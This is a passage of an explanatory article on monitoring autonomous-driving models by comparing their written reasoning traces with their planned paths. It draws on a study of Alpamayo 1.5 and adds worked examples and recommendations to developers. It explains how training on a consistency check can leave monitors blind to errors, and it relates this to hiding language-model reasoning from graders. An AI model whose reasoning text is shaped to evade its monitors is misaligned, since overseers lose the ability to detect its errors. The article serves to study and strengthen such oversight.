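Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Of the judges that Yu and colleagues timed, only Jev comes close to this rate, because it returns a probability for each possible score without generating text. But almost half of its alarms were false. DeepSeek returns its verdict after more than half of the 6.4-second plan has elapsed. Successive plans overlap, so a monitor may not need to check every one, but nobody has established how many it can skip.

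Requiring two alarms in a row removes many false alarms. With Qwen as the judge, on the 92 outputs with enough history, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

Some errors come from missing evidence. A trace about keeping distance concerns the gap to another vehicle, but the monitor receives data only about the car it monitors. Qwen rejected one such trace, which annotators had accepted, because the car sped up slightly.

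### Did mismatches predict danger?

Yu and colleagues ran the monitors on recorded outputs, so no alarm changed how the car drove. The study has no collision data. Annotators instead marked whether each path would create a hazard if the car followed it.

By that standard, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. However, most outputs had only one annotator, who judged both consistency and safety, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

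With Opus as its judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths. Because there were so few unsafe paths, the 95% confidence interval for this detection rate is wide, from about 45% to 94%. The monitor also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, 14 of them for real mismatches that the annotators considered harmless. If the same rate held on the road, a car planning ten times a second would average about two unnecessary alarms per second.

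Monitors that ignored the text did worse. One raised an alarm when another road user was in the area the car could reach within two seconds. It caught 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms. The better of two versions of an image-anomaly detector caught 3, with 16 false alarms. Yu and colleagues describe these monitors as simple reference points. AlpaSim doesn't provide the traffic-light states and physical boundaries that stronger safety monitors need, so it remains unclear whether the text adds anything to a good monitor that checks only the path.

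The test also left out 8 of the 17 paths that annotators marked as unsafe across all 150 outputs, because people had already removed the outputs with unreliable traces. A monitor in a car would have no labels showing which traces were unreliable, and it would miss any unsafe path that matched its trace.

To get more unsafe cases, the researchers ran Alpamayo 1.5 on 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and kept 15 outputs with a reliable trace and an unsafe path, 10 of which were mismatches. The monitors that used a language model or Jev as judge flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, and the rule-based monitor flagged 4. All 15 paths were unsafe, so this set can't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise in such scenes.

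### When training uses the monitor's own check

This kind of alarm depends on the trace and the path making different mistakes. Suppose each scene allows two manoeuvres, passing and waiting, and only one is right. The trace and the path are each wrong in 10% of scenes, independently. The table shows the results for 100 scenes before and after training makes the two always agree.

| | Before training | Always agree, errors stay at 10% | Always agree, errors fall to 5% |
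|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 90 | 95 |
| Only the trace wrong | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the path wrong | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Alarms | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong paths flagged | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

Before training, the alarm detects 90% of the wrong paths, and half of all alarms are for wrong paths. After training, it detects no wrong paths, even if the car drives twice as well.

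Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm prevented the mistake, only one wrong path per 100 scenes would get through before training, so the trained model would need an error rate below 1% to be safer. If nobody acted on the alarms, any drop in the error rate would improve safety.

Agreement doesn't have to be perfect for this to matter. A monitor can't flag more wrong paths than there are mismatches, so

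share of wrong paths flagged ≤ mismatch rate / error rate of the paths

After consistency training, about 1.2% of DriveMA's outputs were mismatched. If 10% of its paths took the wrong manoeuvre, a monitor using the same check could flag at most about 12% of those wrong paths.

In *WorkDrive*, the model's agreement rounded to 100.0% after reinforcement learning, so at most one of the 2,032 validation samples was a mismatch. The check used in training could therefore have flagged no more than one of the roughly 143 remaining collisions. How much warning the training removed depends on how many of the collisions before reinforcement learning came with a mismatch.

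Alpamayo 1.5 hasn't reached this point, since people still found mismatches in 26% of the outputs with reliable traces. The rule-based monitor flagged a similar share, 22%, but only 9 of its 22 alarms were real mismatches, so a developer who looked only at the overall rate could wrongly conclude that the rule worked well.

The rule may have done poorly because training removed the mismatches the rule could recognize and left those it couldn't. But a crude rule might do just as badly on a model that had never trained on it, and the reconstruction may differ from NVIDIA's original. Running the same monitor on the model from before reinforcement learning would help distinguish these explanations, but Yu and colleagues tested only the released version.

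NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), repeats the 37% improvement in consistency from the earlier experiment, next to a note to update the number for the 10-billion-parameter model. The card therefore doesn't show whether this model improved by the same amount.

Training on the check could also make an alarm more informative. In Yu and colleagues' data, 19 of the 26 mismatches were harmless. If training mostly removed mismatches like these, a larger share of the remaining alarms would indicate danger. Training can therefore make alarms more or less informative, and a detection rate measured before training no longer applies afterwards.

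### Checking the trace against independent perception

If the path really follows the text, all the planner's errors start in the text, so a monitor can catch more by comparing the text with the road than by checking whether the text and path agree.

Suppose a planner's actions always match its trace, and the trace is wrong in 10% of scenes. A separate perception system, with its own sensors and software, also picks the wrong manoeuvre in 10% of scenes, independently of the planner. In every 100 scenes, comparing the system's choice with the trace will flag 9 of the 10 wrong traces, which restores the detection rate lost when the planner's actions always matched its trace. The comparison will also flag 9 correct traces, so half of the alarms will again be false.

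Checking the trace against sensor data can catch a bad plan before the car carries it out. Suppose the trace for passing a parked car reads, "Nudge left since no traffic is coming," but the radar detects an approaching lorry. If the planned path stays in the lane for the first second, the monitor has time to reject the plan before the car crosses the line.

A monitor could compare the path with the radar data and ignore the text, but the text gives the reason for the path. If a car is holding its speed some distance from a red light, the path alone doesn't show whether the network has registered the light. The trace "Keep speed since the light is green" shows that it hasn't, and identifies the light as the object the monitor should check.

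But if the path doesn't depend on the text, correcting the trace won't correct the plan. The path might brake despite the false claim about the green light, making the alarm unnecessary. In an unfamiliar scene, the path might run the light despite a true trace, even if the two had always agreed in training. So a developer would need to establish several things before relying on this kind of monitor.

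If the trace is replaced with one that describes a different manoeuvre, the path has to follow the new trace in most scenes where that manoeuvre is possible. Alpamayo 1.5's path shifts only modestly when researchers change its text, so the model would probably fail a strict version of this test.

The perception system has to make different mistakes from the planner. In the example, if it were also wrong in 5 of the 10 scenes where the trace was wrong, it would catch only half of the bad plans. Its average accuracy wouldn't reveal this overlap, so developers would have to count how often both systems fail in the same scene, especially in glare, fog or darkness, which can affect both.

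The monitor also has to interpret the claims in the traces. Among traces that gave lanes or lane markings as a reason, people judged only 44 of 82 reliable, and checking against a good map might identify many of the unreliable ones. Checking claims about yielding or keeping distance requires tracking other road users over time. Yu and colleagues recommend screening traces for reliability while the car drives, but in their own test people did the screening.

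Finally, the car has to respond to alarms in time, and those responses have to reduce crashes. Sudden braking after a false alarm can cause a collision, so testing whether the monitor makes the car safer requires letting it influence the driving.

### How far the comparison with language models holds

Some language-model developers hide the model's reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning, because rewarding that reasoning could make it less useful to a monitor. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* includes this practice in its guidelines for such training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

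The same concern applies to driving, since a reward computed from the trace can change the text without changing how the model plans. But driving developers would gain less by hiding the trace from graders, because that would only preserve text the model learned by imitating labels, which was never a record of how it chose its path.

Driving models also depend less on their written reasoning than language models do. A language model may need many written steps to solve a hard problem, and those steps can then show how it reached the answer. Alpamayo 1.5 plans almost the same path when researchers delete its trace. But a driving monitor can compare a short trace with a measured path and a real road, and a monitor of a language model's reasoning doesn't always have such direct evidence.

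A consistency reward has to take the text as input. DriveMA updates the declaration and the path separately, which limits the training pressure on the text but doesn't remove it.

### Safeguards for developers

Developers can train with one check and keep a different one for monitoring. The monitoring check should use different evidence and a judge from another model family, so that it doesn't repeat the training check's mistakes. Developers also have to keep it out of decisions such as which version of the model to release, because picking the best of many versions by their score on a check is a mild form of training on it.

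NVIDIA lists teaching smaller models for vehicles and evaluating the outputs of such models among the uses for Alpamayo 1.5. A team that used it for both would also risk approving errors that the smaller model had learned from it.

Even a separate check can't find an error that the trace and the path share, so the monitor also needs independent perception.

Developers should also measure the monitor again after each round of training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar practice for language models, in which the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour during training and before deployment. For a driving model, people would label new outputs from each version and count how many wrong paths the monitor flags. Measuring a detection rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 wrong paths. Yu and colleagues found 9 unsafe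 paths per 100 among reliable traces. At that rate, people would have to label about 1,500 outputs, and probably many more on ordinary roads.

Before release, developers should run text-swap tests on the exact version they plan to ship and count how often the path the car will follow carries out the manoeuvre in the swapped text. They should report lane changes, stops and nudges separately, because the path may follow the text for some manoeuvres but not others. If the path rarely follows the text, the monitor shouldn't treat the trace as the plan, although engineers can still use mismatches between the two to find scenes worth reviewing.

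The response to an alarm should depend on how reliable the alarm is. When the lane-aware monitors raised an alarm only for the lowest score, 77% to 88% of alarms were correct, depending on the judge, but they caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. That setting suits a disruptive response, such as switching to a fallback manoeuvre. With an alarm for any score below 5, the monitors caught at least 92% of the mismatches, but more than half of the alarms were false. That many false alarms is acceptable if the response is to save the plan for later review.

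Developers should report agreement, dependence and grounding as separate figures. The scenes in Yu and colleagues' study provide only two of these figures for Alpamayo 1.5.

| Property | What to report | Result for Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Share of traces whose claims about the scene are true and visible | 107 of 150 |
| Agreement | Share of paths that carry out the stated manoeuvre, according to people or a separate check | 74 of 100 with reliable traces |
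| Dependence | Share of replacement traces that the path carries out | Not tested |

The agreement figure covers only traces that passed the reliability check. Of all 150 outputs, 74 (about 49%) had both a reliable trace and a matching path.
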